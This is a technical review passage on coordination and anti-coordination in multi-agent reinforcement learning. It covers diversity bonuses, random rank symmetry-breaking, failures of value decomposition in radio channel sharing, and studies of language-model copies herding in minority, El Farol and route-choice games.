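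A diversity bonus can reward agents for differences that don't help with the task. Suppose two agents earn a team reward of 1 for staying together throughout a 100-step episode. Together, they observe the same things, so Jiang and Lu's classifier can assign each agent's true identity a probability of only 1/2. Each agent receives 1 + 100 × α/2 = 1 + 50α in total. If they stand in opposite corners instead, the classifier can identify them every time, and each receives 100α. Standing apart earns more whenever α is above 0.02.

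The problem is worst when the task's reward is rare and the bonus arrives at every step. It can also occur in anti-coordination tasks. If two agents have to cover targets A and B, they are as easy to tell apart standing in separate empty corners as standing on the targets. The bonus helps only if agents that become different are also likely to find the team reward.

Adding identifiers could make the bonus useless in another way. If the observations given to the classifier included an identifier for each agent, the classifier would always be right, and every agent would receive the full bonus without changing its behaviour.

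DiCo can also force useless differences, as it does in the task with a common goal. But agents can't earn extra reward by exceeding D, and they can put the required differences where they do the least harm. Both methods rely on a designer to judge how much the agents should differ.

### Random ranks instead of fixed roles

Agents can also take different roles without having any permanent differences. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, proposed a method called Diamond Attention, in which random numbers rank the agents at every step:

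1. Each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it to the team.
2. Each agent ignores information about any agent with a lower number than its own, but still considers all the landmarks or other tasks.
3. All agents run the same network on the information that remains.

The agent with the highest number ignores all the others, while the one with the lowest considers them all. In the two-target game, both agents can follow the rule "go to A if nobody outranks you, otherwise go to B". The rule is deterministic once the agents have drawn their numbers, but the random draw breaks the symmetry that identical deterministic policies can't break alone.

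Patil and colleagues also calculate how much randomness agents need. If two agents each draw k random bits and share them, their strings match with probability 1/2ᵏ. With one bit each, they can separate half the time, which is no better than choosing targets by coin toss. With ten bits each, they can separate 99.9% of the time.

The table gives success rates in games where every agent must choose a different action. The first number is the rate when agents take their most probable action, and the second is the rate when they sample from their policies. In MAT (Multi-Agent Transformer), agents choose in a fixed order, and later agents see the earlier choices. The other baselines include MAPPO, independent PPO and QMIX.

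| Training | Test | Diamond Attention | MAT | Other baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, 2 actions | Same | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| 3 agents, 3 actions | Same | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.22 |
| 2 agents, 3 actions | 3 agents, 3 actions | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.44 | 0.0 / 0.22 |

The baselines scored 0.5 and 0.22, exactly what uniform random choice would score, so these agents behaved as if they had identical policies. Separate networks, or a shared network with identifiers, could also score 1, as they did in Tessera and colleagues' one-step games. Diamond Attention is therefore most useful when agents can't have fixed labels or when the team size changes.

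Yet agents that trained in pairs scored 0 when tested in threes, below the 0.22 for random choice. A likely reason is that two agents need only two of the three actions. If the higher-ranked agent learns to choose A and the other B, neither has any reason to choose C. Three agents that use only two actions can never all choose differently. Training also failed with five agents and five actions, where random choice succeeds only 3.8% of the time.

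Patil and colleagues had more success with changing team sizes in Simple Spread. They trained a policy with four agents and tested it, without retraining, on teams of two to eight. Reward per agent fell as the teams grew, but it stayed higher than with two other methods that can handle different team sizes.

It isn't clear how much the random ranks contributed to this result. Agents in Simple Spread can also use their positions to choose different landmarks, and the network can process any number of agents with or without ranks. In a food-collecting task where new food appeared at random places, agents without ranks did about as well as agents with them. Patil and colleagues explain that the agents' surroundings already differed enough to distinguish them.

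The ranks made more difference when the researchers moved agents from one StarCraft battle to a larger one. Agents with ranks won the larger battle 49.7% of the time, while agents without them never won. In the original battle, the ranks lowered the win rate from 100% to 83.2%.

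## Radio channel sharing and the failure of value decomposition

Radio transmitters that share a band must spread out across its channels, because those on the same channel interfere with each other. In dynamic spectrum access, the channels belong to licensed primary users, who transmit only part of the time. Unlicensed secondary users choose a channel in each time slot and try to avoid both the primary users and one another. Engineers measure throughput in bits per second per hertz (bps/Hz), the data rate per unit of bandwidth.

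In a comparison of fourteen methods for sharing radio channels, value decomposition achieved less than half the throughput of choosing channels at random. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Distributed Dynamic Spectrum Access* (2021) had earlier proposed QMIX, a value decomposition method, for secondary users, partly because transmitters trained with it can act without exchanging messages.

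### Why individual values can't fit the payoffs

Consider the two-target game with channels A and B as the targets. VDN, which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced, could reproduce its payoffs as sums of individual values only if

Q₁(A) + Q₂(A) = 0 and Q₁(B) + Q₂(B) = 0,

Q₁(A) + Q₂(B) = 1 and Q₁(B) + Q₂(A) = 1.

The values of the two matching pairs add up to 0, and those of the two differing pairs to 2. Both totals are sums of the same four individual values, so they would have to be equal, and no solution exists. If all four pairs are equally common in the training data, the closest fit assigns each pair a value of 1/2, which gives neither agent a reason to prefer a channel.

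QMIX fails for a related reason. Its team value can never fall when one agent's value rises, so if agent 1 values A above B, the team value of A must be at least as high as that of B, whatever agent 2 does. But in this game, A is better only when agent 2 picks B. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such reversals arise naturally in radio, where a channel's value depends on who else is using it.

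More flexible methods still have to satisfy a condition called individual-global-max. *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Baisero, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the requirement that the best joint actions be exactly the combinations of the agents' individual best actions. In this game, the best joint actions are (A, B) and (B, A). To include both, each agent must rate A and B equally, but then (A, A) and (B, B) would count as best too. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) proved that no method satisfying the condition can represent this game, whether or not the agents share a network. This includes QPLEX, which can represent any payoffs that meet the condition.

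The proof for QPLEX depends on (A, B) and (B, A) having exactly equal payoffs. If (A, B) had a payoff of 1.001 and (B, A) had a payoff of 1, there would be a single best pair and QPLEX could represent the payoffs exactly, though VDN and QMIX still couldn't. Exact ties are probably rare between real transmitters, which differ in position and signal strength.

The coordination game causes the same difficulty, because swapping the ones and zeros leaves the two totals unequal. But when A and B are tied, agents that break the tie in the same way earn 1 in the coordination game and 0 in the anti-coordination game.

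### Finding a good arrangement anyway

Agents can find a good joint action without knowing what every joint action is worth. Fu and colleagues first trained VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on all four action pairs equally often, and none fitted the payoffs. When the agents instead generated their own data, usually taking the action they valued most and occasionally a random one, all three methods learned that one of the two winning pairs was worth about 1.

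The accuracy of VDN's values depends on the data. Suppose agent 1 favours A, agent 2 favours B, and each tries its other channel 5% of the time. Most of the data then come from (A, B), which pays 1. The best additive fit values this pair at 0.995, each clash at 0.095 and (B, A) at −0.805. The last value is badly wrong, because (B, A) also pays 1, but the agents almost never try that pair and have no need to.

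If both agents favour A instead, each earns a reward 5% of the time when it picks A and 95% of the time when it tries B. Both therefore learn to prefer B and clash there. Agents with separate value functions may come to prefer different channels by chance, but agents with the same value function and the same observations keep clashing. They earn 0.095 per round, much less than the 0.5 they would earn by choosing at random.

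Fu and colleagues also tested a multi-step task in which two agents start at opposite ends of a narrow bridge and have to swap places. Only one can cross at a time, so the other has to wait. The table gives average rewards over three seeds, and values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Best possible | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 |
| Policy gradient, shared network with identifiers | −0.48 |
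| Policy gradient, shared network without identifiers | −0.64 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 |

Fu and colleagues attribute the poor results of QMIX and QPLEX to limits on what these methods can represent. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the policy-gradient methods also learn differently. The value decomposition results also varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 1.30.

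*The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives a milder example from maintenance planning, in which two agents each decide whether to repair a failed part and the system needs only one working part. If a repair costs 1 and a system failure costs 10, the team earns −10 with no repairs, −1 with one and −2 with two. Averaged over the other agent's two actions, repairing earns −1.5 and doing nothing earns −5.5, so VDN fitted with equal weight on all four outcomes makes both agents repair.

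In a simulated four-part system that needed only one working part, the best value-decomposition policy cost 12.5% more than a near-optimal central plan. The excess averaged 10.3% across the decentralised methods, so other methods also performed poorly. When all four parts had to work, the average fell to 0.3%. Decentralised learning therefore added more cost when the agents had to avoid duplicating one another's work than when every part was needed.

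### Policies that choose in sequence

Agents can avoid clashes by choosing one after another. Fu and colleagues used an autoregressive policy, in which each agent observes the choices of those before it. For two agents, the probability of a pair of actions is

π(a₁, a₂) = π₁(a₁) π₂(a₂ | a₁).

Agent 1 can choose a channel by coin toss, and agent 2 can take the other. The team then always succeeds and uses both winning arrangements equally often.

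In the permutation game, n agents must choose n different actions. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward. In tests, separately trained policies settled on one of the 24, while sequential policies learned to use all of them. In theory, the entropy of the joint action can reach ln 24, or about 3.18, for an optimal sequential policy, but is 0 for an optimal policy whose agents choose independently.

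Both kinds of policy can earn the full reward in this game, so choosing in sequence adds variety without raising the maximum reward. Variety could still help a radio network, for example by letting transmitters take turns on the best channel. But each agent has to find out the earlier agents' choices before it acts, which takes time and uses some of the spectrum they are trying to share. Fu and colleagues also found that their sequential policies took longer to train, particularly in large teams.

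Agents may not need to observe every earlier choice. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, studied team rewards that are sums of terms for pairs of agents. They proved that an agent needs to observe only the choices of earlier agents that share a term with it or with a later agent. In a row of transmitters where each interferes only with its neighbours, each needs to observe only one earlier choice. If every transmitter interferes with every other, each must observe all the earlier choices. The proof assumes that all agents observe the full state and that each agent's policy is the best available given the choices it observes.

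Another approach lets agents exchange information and then choose at the same time. In *Action-Graph Policies*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) use a network that compares all the agents' available actions and gives each agent a summary before it chooses. They report success rates of 80–95% on coordination tasks that include penalties for making the same choice, compared with 10–25% for other methods.

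Their case against independent policies is weaker than these results suggest. In their example, exactly two of five drones must climb, and they calculate that independent policies succeed at most 34.56% of the time. But the calculation gives every drone the same 2/5 probability of climbing. Independent policies that differ can succeed every time if two particular drones always climb and the other three never do. The 34.56% limit therefore applies only to identical policies, like the limits calculated earlier for teams that need a fixed number of agents in a role.

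### Fourteen methods on shared channels

*Value Decomposition Fails in Anti-Coordination* (2026) compares fourteen methods in a simulated radio network. Signals undergo Rayleigh fading, the kind of random change in strength that reflections cause, and primary users switch on and off at random. The table gives the main results, with five seeds for the learning methods.

| Method | Throughput (bps/Hz) |
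|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.10 |
| Independent PPO | About 1.09 |
| COMA-lite, two of five seeds | About 1.09 |
| COMA-lite, other three seeds | About 0.09 |
| VDN, QMIX and QPLEX | 0.34 to 0.43 |

COMA-lite uses counterfactual credit assignment, which estimates an agent's contribution by comparing the team's result with the results that agent's other actions would have produced. This should help attribute a collision to the transmitter that caused it. The method succeeded in two of five runs, so it can work, but its success rate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 85%).

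None of the attempted remedies brought value decomposition up to the level of random choice. The researchers added agent identifiers, trained more often on stored experience, and let agents sense the primary users or stay idle. Extending training to 52,500 steps, 2.2 times the original length, made the results worse. With 50 users, VDN achieved 0.157 bps/Hz, QMIX 0.164 and QPLEX 0.168, compared with 0.299 for random choice. These results are little more than half of random throughput, although the relative gap was smaller than in the main comparison.

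The two-agent proof alone does not easily explain these failures. QPLEX can represent more payoffs than VDN and QMIX, and identifiers let agents that share a network choose different channels, although interference between their updates can still keep the agents alike. Stored experience may be part of the problem. Value-decomposition methods usually learn from it, and much of it comes from early training, when agents were exploring at random. Such data resemble the evenly spread data that none of the methods could fit in Fu and colleagues' test, and they may no longer reflect the agents' current choices.

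Value decomposition scored well above COMA-lite's failed runs, so the agents probably didn't all crowd onto one channel. It would fit the results better if they spread out only partially.

### Matching random choice

Independent PPO avoided this collapse, but its throughput of about 1.09 was no better than that of random choice, which had a 95% confidence interval of 1.096 to 1.110. One would expect this result if the agents had learned to choose channels at random, as Tessera and colleagues' shared networks did in the one-step Specialisation game. According to the study, policy-gradient methods were the only learned methods that consistently matched or beat the random baselines. Matching them is an advantage over value decomposition, but it isn't evidence that the agents learned to divide up the channels.

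Agents can gain a lot by dividing the channels among themselves. Suppose ten transmitters share ten equally good channels, and any collision destroys the data. If each transmitter picks a channel at random, each transmission succeeds with probability 0.9⁹, or 39%. With one transmitter per channel, every transmission succeeds, and throughput is about 2.6 times as high.

Algorithms designed for this problem are therefore a better benchmark than random choice, and a policy-gradient method would have to approach their performance to show that it had solved the problem. The fourteen methods include two such algorithms, Musical Chairs and SIC-MMAB, which come from research on multi-player bandits, where several players repeatedly choose among options with unknown rewards. In Musical Chairs, transmitters first sample channels at random to estimate their quality and the number of users. They then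 pick randomly among the best channels until they find a free one, and keep it, much as in the keep-or-redraw rule. In SIC-MMAB, players also collide deliberately to send each other information.

### Where value decomposition does better

Wang and colleagues tested eight learning algorithms on radio links between vehicles. Each link chose one of four channels and a power level, and all agents received a team reward based on data rates. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference solution gets 1. In the smallest task, the reference solution was the true optimum.

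In that task, four agents each made one choice, with the vehicles in fixed positions. All eight algorithms scored between 0.98 and 1.00. VDN and QMIX found the best joint action in 91% of runs, compared with 68% for independent Q-learners and about half for the policy-gradient methods. Value decomposition therefore found good channel choices even though it can't represent every payoff. The links' different positions may have helped by making one arrangement better than the others.

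The table gives the scores with 16 agents, whose signals also faded over time.

| Task | Independent Q-learning | VDN and QMIX | Simpler policy gradient (A2C) | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle layout | 0.82 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.95 |
| Many layouts, full information | 0.33–0.35 | 0.35–0.38 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Many layouts, local information | 0.52–0.55 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.84–0.87 |

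Value decomposition scored far below PPO when one policy had to work for many layouts, but so did independent Q-learning, which doesn't decompose a team value. So the main weakness here seems to be learning action values in a varied environment, rather than adding them up. Giving the agents less information raised VDN's score from 0.35 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues trained PPO on more than six times as many steps as the value-based methods, though the computing time was similar.

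*Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with no fading and at most one agent allowed per channel, QMIX came close to the best possible throughput as the number of channels increased. Together with the vehicle results, this shows that value decomposition can work in some channel-sharing tasks.

### From simulated to real networks

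A simulator with fading and intermittent primary users can test whether a method copes with noisy rewards and changing channels, but its results also depend on the researchers' choice of reward. All fourteen methods in the comparison collided with primary users at a rate of about 0.375, the same rate as random choice. Random choice ignores primary users, so this suggests that the learned policies didn't avoid them either.

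The study argues that this behaviour makes sense given the reward, because avoiding busy channels would crowd the agents onto the remaining ones. Suppose ten secondary users share eight channels, three of which are busy, and every collision destroys the data. Each user succeeds 19% of the time if they all choose at random among the eight channels, but 13% of the time if they all choose at random among the five free ones. With three secondary users, however, avoiding the busy channels raises the success rate from 48% to 64%.

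The argument also assumes that the users can't coordinate. If five of the ten each took a different free channel and the others stayed silent, half the users would succeed without disturbing any primary (licensed) users. A real network would have to protect primary users even if that lowered secondary throughput, so a reward that makes frequent collisions worthwhile is unsuitable for deployment.

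Real transmitters may also fail to detect one another's signals, misclassify a channel as busy or free, or share the band with devices that follow other rules. Learning methods may rank differently under these conditions than they do in simulation.

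## Crowded bars and congested roads

Radio channels, like many other resources, become less useful as more users share them. Economists and physicists have studied repeated choices between such resources since the 1990s, and researchers have recently begun using copies of a language model as the players.

### The El Farol bar and the minority game

W. Brian Arthur introduced the El Farol bar problem in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Each week, 100 people separately decide whether to go. Those who go have a good time if at most 60 turn up, and would rather have stayed home if more do.

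When everyone acts on the same forecast, their actions make it wrong. Suppose everyone expects the same attendance as last week. If 30 people went last week, everyone expects a quiet bar and all 100 go. The next week everyone expects 100 and nobody goes, and the week after that everyone goes again. Attendance averages 50, but the bar is always either packed or empty. If each person instead goes independently with probability 0.6, attendance averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 5, even though everyone still has the same policy.

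Selfishness can waste the bar's capacity even when people choose independently. Suppose going earns 1 if the bar isn't overcrowded and −1 if it is, while staying at home earns 0. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person goes with probability about 0.6. Going is then worth no more than staying at home, so everyone's expected payoff is zero. If everyone went with probability 0.5, the bar would be overcrowded less than 2% of the time and the group would earn about 48 out of a possible 60, but each person could gain by going more often. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* compares the bar problem to the prisoner's dilemma for this reason.

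Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem in 1997 into the minority game. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. Neither side is better in advance, so each usually gets half the agents on average, and performance depends on how much the numbers fluctuate. The standard measure is the variance of the difference between the two sides' numbers, divided by the number of agents. It is 1 if all agents flip coins and N if all N agents move as a block. *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* describes agents that each draw a few forecasting rules at random and use whichever has worked best. In some settings, these agents did better than coin flips, with fluctuations well below 1.

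### Learning too fast

*Minority Games* (2008) reviews a simple learning rule for this game. Each agent keeps a score U and chooses side +1 with probability e^U/(e^U + e^(−U)). After each round, every agent's score changes by −ΓA/N, where A is the number of agents on side +1 minus the number on side −1, and Γ is the learning rate. All agents receive the same update, so agents that start with equal scores always have identical policies.

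Below a critical learning rate, the variance of A grows in proportion to N, as it would if agents chose by coin flip. Above that rate, it grows with N², because a fixed share of the population moves together. For a large population with equal starting scores, A/N is close to tanh U, so each round changes the score from U to U − Γ tanh U. Near zero, this is roughly (1 − Γ)U, so the score shrinks toward zero if Γ is below 2. If Γ is larger, the score grows and changes sign every round. At Γ = 3, eventually about 93% of the agents choose one side in one round and about 93% choose the other side in the next.

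*Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) describes a remedy in which winners stay and each loser switches with a fixed probability p. Suppose 101 agents split 60 to 41. If p is 1/2, about 30 of the 60 losers move and create a crowd of 71 on the other side. If p is 0.16, about 10 move and the sides are nearly equal. The right p depends on the number of agents, so the agents must know that number.

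### Fifty copies of one model on two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, compared learning agents, language models and people in a route-choice game. Each day, every player chooses one of two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of players using it. If the players split evenly, each takes 60 minutes and nobody gains by switching. Selfishness alone therefore adds no travel time, unlike in the earlier example of a wide and a narrow road. If 50 players flip coins, they average 60.8 minutes.

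The learning agents estimated the travel time on each road and favoured the one that seemed faster, without always choosing it. When 50 of them learned only from their own trips, they spread out about as evenly as if they had chosen by coin flip. When they also saw both roads' times from the previous day, they tended to switch roads together, and an average of 94% were on the busier road.

The language-model agents were 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off and no training on the game. Each prompt gave the rules, the roads the agent had chosen and its travel times for the last five days, and an instruction to consider how others might react. Some prompts added a message that all the agents saw. The table gives typical results over ten runs of 60 days each.

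| Daily message | Travel time (minutes) | Share on the busier road | Agents changing road each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 98% | 99% |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 | 73% | 66% |
| Tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 | 63% | about 70% |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 97% | 7% |
| Coin flips (calculated) | 60.8 | 56% | 50% |

Without a message, the agents' memories of their own trips were enough to synchronise them. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road. From then on, nearly every agent switched roads every day.

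The warning kept almost all the agents on one road, apparently because each expected the others to move to the empty one. None of the ten populations left this pattern within 100 days, although it isn't an equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road takes 95 minutes and could cut this to 26 by switching alone.

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes a model's output more random, made almost no difference. Reasoning shortened GPT-5.4 mini's average trip under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, stayed stuck on one road even with the tip alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never got fully stuck, and the warning added only 3 to 5 minutes to their trips.

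Travel time was shorter when agents got different information. In groups of 20, it was 71 minutes when everyone saw yesterday's times and 95 minutes when everyone got the tip and warning. It was 65 minutes when five agents got the tip and warning and the other 15 saw yesterday's times.

People did about as well as if they had chosen roads by flipping coins. Ezaki and colleagues put 240 people into 12 rooms of 20 and paid them more for shorter trips. Their trips averaged about 62 minutes over the 40 days, both when they saw yesterday's times and when they got the tip and warning. In groups of the same size, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 73 minutes in the first case and 96 in the second. Some people consistently took the road that had been less crowded and others consistently avoided it, while the model's copies all behaved much alike. This variety may explain why people kept traffic balanced, but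 the experiment didn't isolate its effect, and the people and models also had different incentives.

In rooms with 5 people and 15 agents, all copies of the model, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes, and the agents averaged 80. These times are scores in a game, so they can't show whether navigation apps crowd real roads.

### Language models at the bar

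A prompt in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) tells each model to go to the bar if it predicts that few enough others will go, and otherwise to stay home. Copies that make the same prediction will all choose wrongly, as in the shared forecast example.

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested groups of three or four models in a similar game. The prompt gave the group size, the capacity and recent attendance. Players scored 1 for going when there was room or staying away when the bar was overcrowded, and −1 otherwise. With four players and room for two, the bar was overcrowded in 72.5% of rounds for larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% for smaller ones, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If each player went with probability 1/2, the bar would be overcrowded in 31.25% of rounds on average.

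Mori and Johnson suggest that stronger models do worse because they reason alike, but selfishness could account for much of the overcrowding. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each player goes with probability 0.65 and the bar is overcrowded 57% of the time, slightly more often than with the smaller models. Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that the runs with larger and smaller models may have differed in other ways, including the personalities in the prompts.

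In another test, three players were all given the same personality and chose whether to go to a bar with room for one. Cautious players overcrowded it in 25% of rounds, about the same as if each had gone at random a third of the time (25.9%). Contrarians overcrowded it in 70% of rounds, players told to follow trends in 81% and optimists in 89%. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated, so they overcrowded the bar mainly because each went too often. Independent players who each go 80% of the time would overcrowd it in 90% of rounds.

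Low overcrowding isn't always a success, because some players can still go many rounds without getting a place. Across all the experiments, the longest such streak averaged 73.5 rounds for players who seldom went.

Communication doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to one another. Mori and Johnson report that the agents formed social groups and that attendance hovered slightly above capacity.

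The minority game makes it easier to detect copies choosing the same side together, because neither side is more attractive in advance. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran the game with 11 agents. Each agent's prompt listed the last three winning sides and the agent's own recent choices and payoffs. Winners earned 1 and losers −1.

| 11 agents | Average payoff | Fluctuations |
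|---|---|---|
| Best possible (calculated) | −0.09 | – |
| Coin flips (calculated) | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| All Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.40 | 2.59 |

Flash-Lite did about as well as coin flips, and Pro, the stronger model, did worse. A group of six Pro and five Flash-Lite agents had fluctuations of 1.60, but the Pro agents earned 0.33 less per round than the Flash-Lite agents. A single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents earned 0.11 more, though this difference was within the noise. Each group had only two or three runs.

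Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number, which it could use or ignore. Fluctuations in the group with six Pro agents fell to 1.06, but this result comes from a single run, and the agents seldom used the number to randomize their choices.

### Keeping copies apart

Copies of a model sometimes give the same answer when they are rewarded for differing, even in simple one-shot tasks with many possible answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from 2025 and earlier to name things such as a city or a colour, with a reward only if another player gave a different answer. Two copies of the same model matched 27% of the time on average, compared with 4% for two people.

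Pairing different models cut the matching rate to 8%. Higher temperatures and personas based on real participants also reduced matching between copies, but not to the human level. Telling a model that it faced an exact copy of itself lowered the rate by only two percentage points. Asking the model to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random lowered the rate to 12%, so the models could produce more variety than they did when simply told to differ.

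A prompt can have a higher success rate than other prompts and still not beat random choice. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a Qwen model ten steps to collect eight targets. If both chose the same target, neither got it. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the copies finished 40.7% of the time. Asking each to predict the other's choice raised this to 72.7%.

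Uniform random choice would do much better. Two agents that choose at random among the remaining targets pick different ones with probability 7/8 when eight are left, 5/6 when six are left, 3/4 when four are left and 1/2 when two are left. They would need 5.7 steps on average and would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time.

Each copy also had a label, "Leader" or "Follower", which served as an agent identifier. The labels alone didn't help when the temperature was zero, because they didn't specify which targets each copy should take. In their own prompt, Yuan and colleagues told each copy to work out a division of the targets and take the part that went with its label. The copies then succeeded 99.3% of the time, only slightly more often than with random choice, but they wasted about 15% of steps on clashes, compared with about 30%.

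Some stronger models may use such labels without detailed instructions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of 13 models that it was playing a copy of itself. Scores ran from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the symmetric equilibrium. In anti-coordination games, several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Identical policies given the same prompt can't score above 0 in the basic game, so Luna's copies must have received different information. They played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have been enough for them to choose different actions.

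Shared information can have the opposite effect. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 16 agents send jobs to two servers, one that could handle six jobs per round and one that could handle two. When copies of GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose the larger server. It rejected ten of the jobs, and those ten agents all moved to the smaller server. The eight still waiting after that all moved back. This happened in all 12 groups. When the counts were hidden, most rejected agents tried the larger server again, and the jobs finished sooner.

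In another test, the agents learned that the larger server had recovered from a failure. Copies of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and completed more jobs when each was given a different number, with no explanation of what it was for, than when all were given the same number.

Mixing models can also make outcomes worse. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used seven agents built on small, older models such as GPT-2. Each model forecast demand for a shared resource, and a single adjustable number determined how far its agent followed or opposed the forecast. Learning changed only this number, so even here the language models were not trained on the game.

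When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, different models that learned in this way overloaded it more often than identical agents that requested it at random. The random agents' request rate matched the capacity, so this result shows the value of a well-chosen random policy, not of identical language models. With more capacity, the different models almost never overloaded the resource. But in a version where agents also formed groups, only three or four requested it even when there was room for more.
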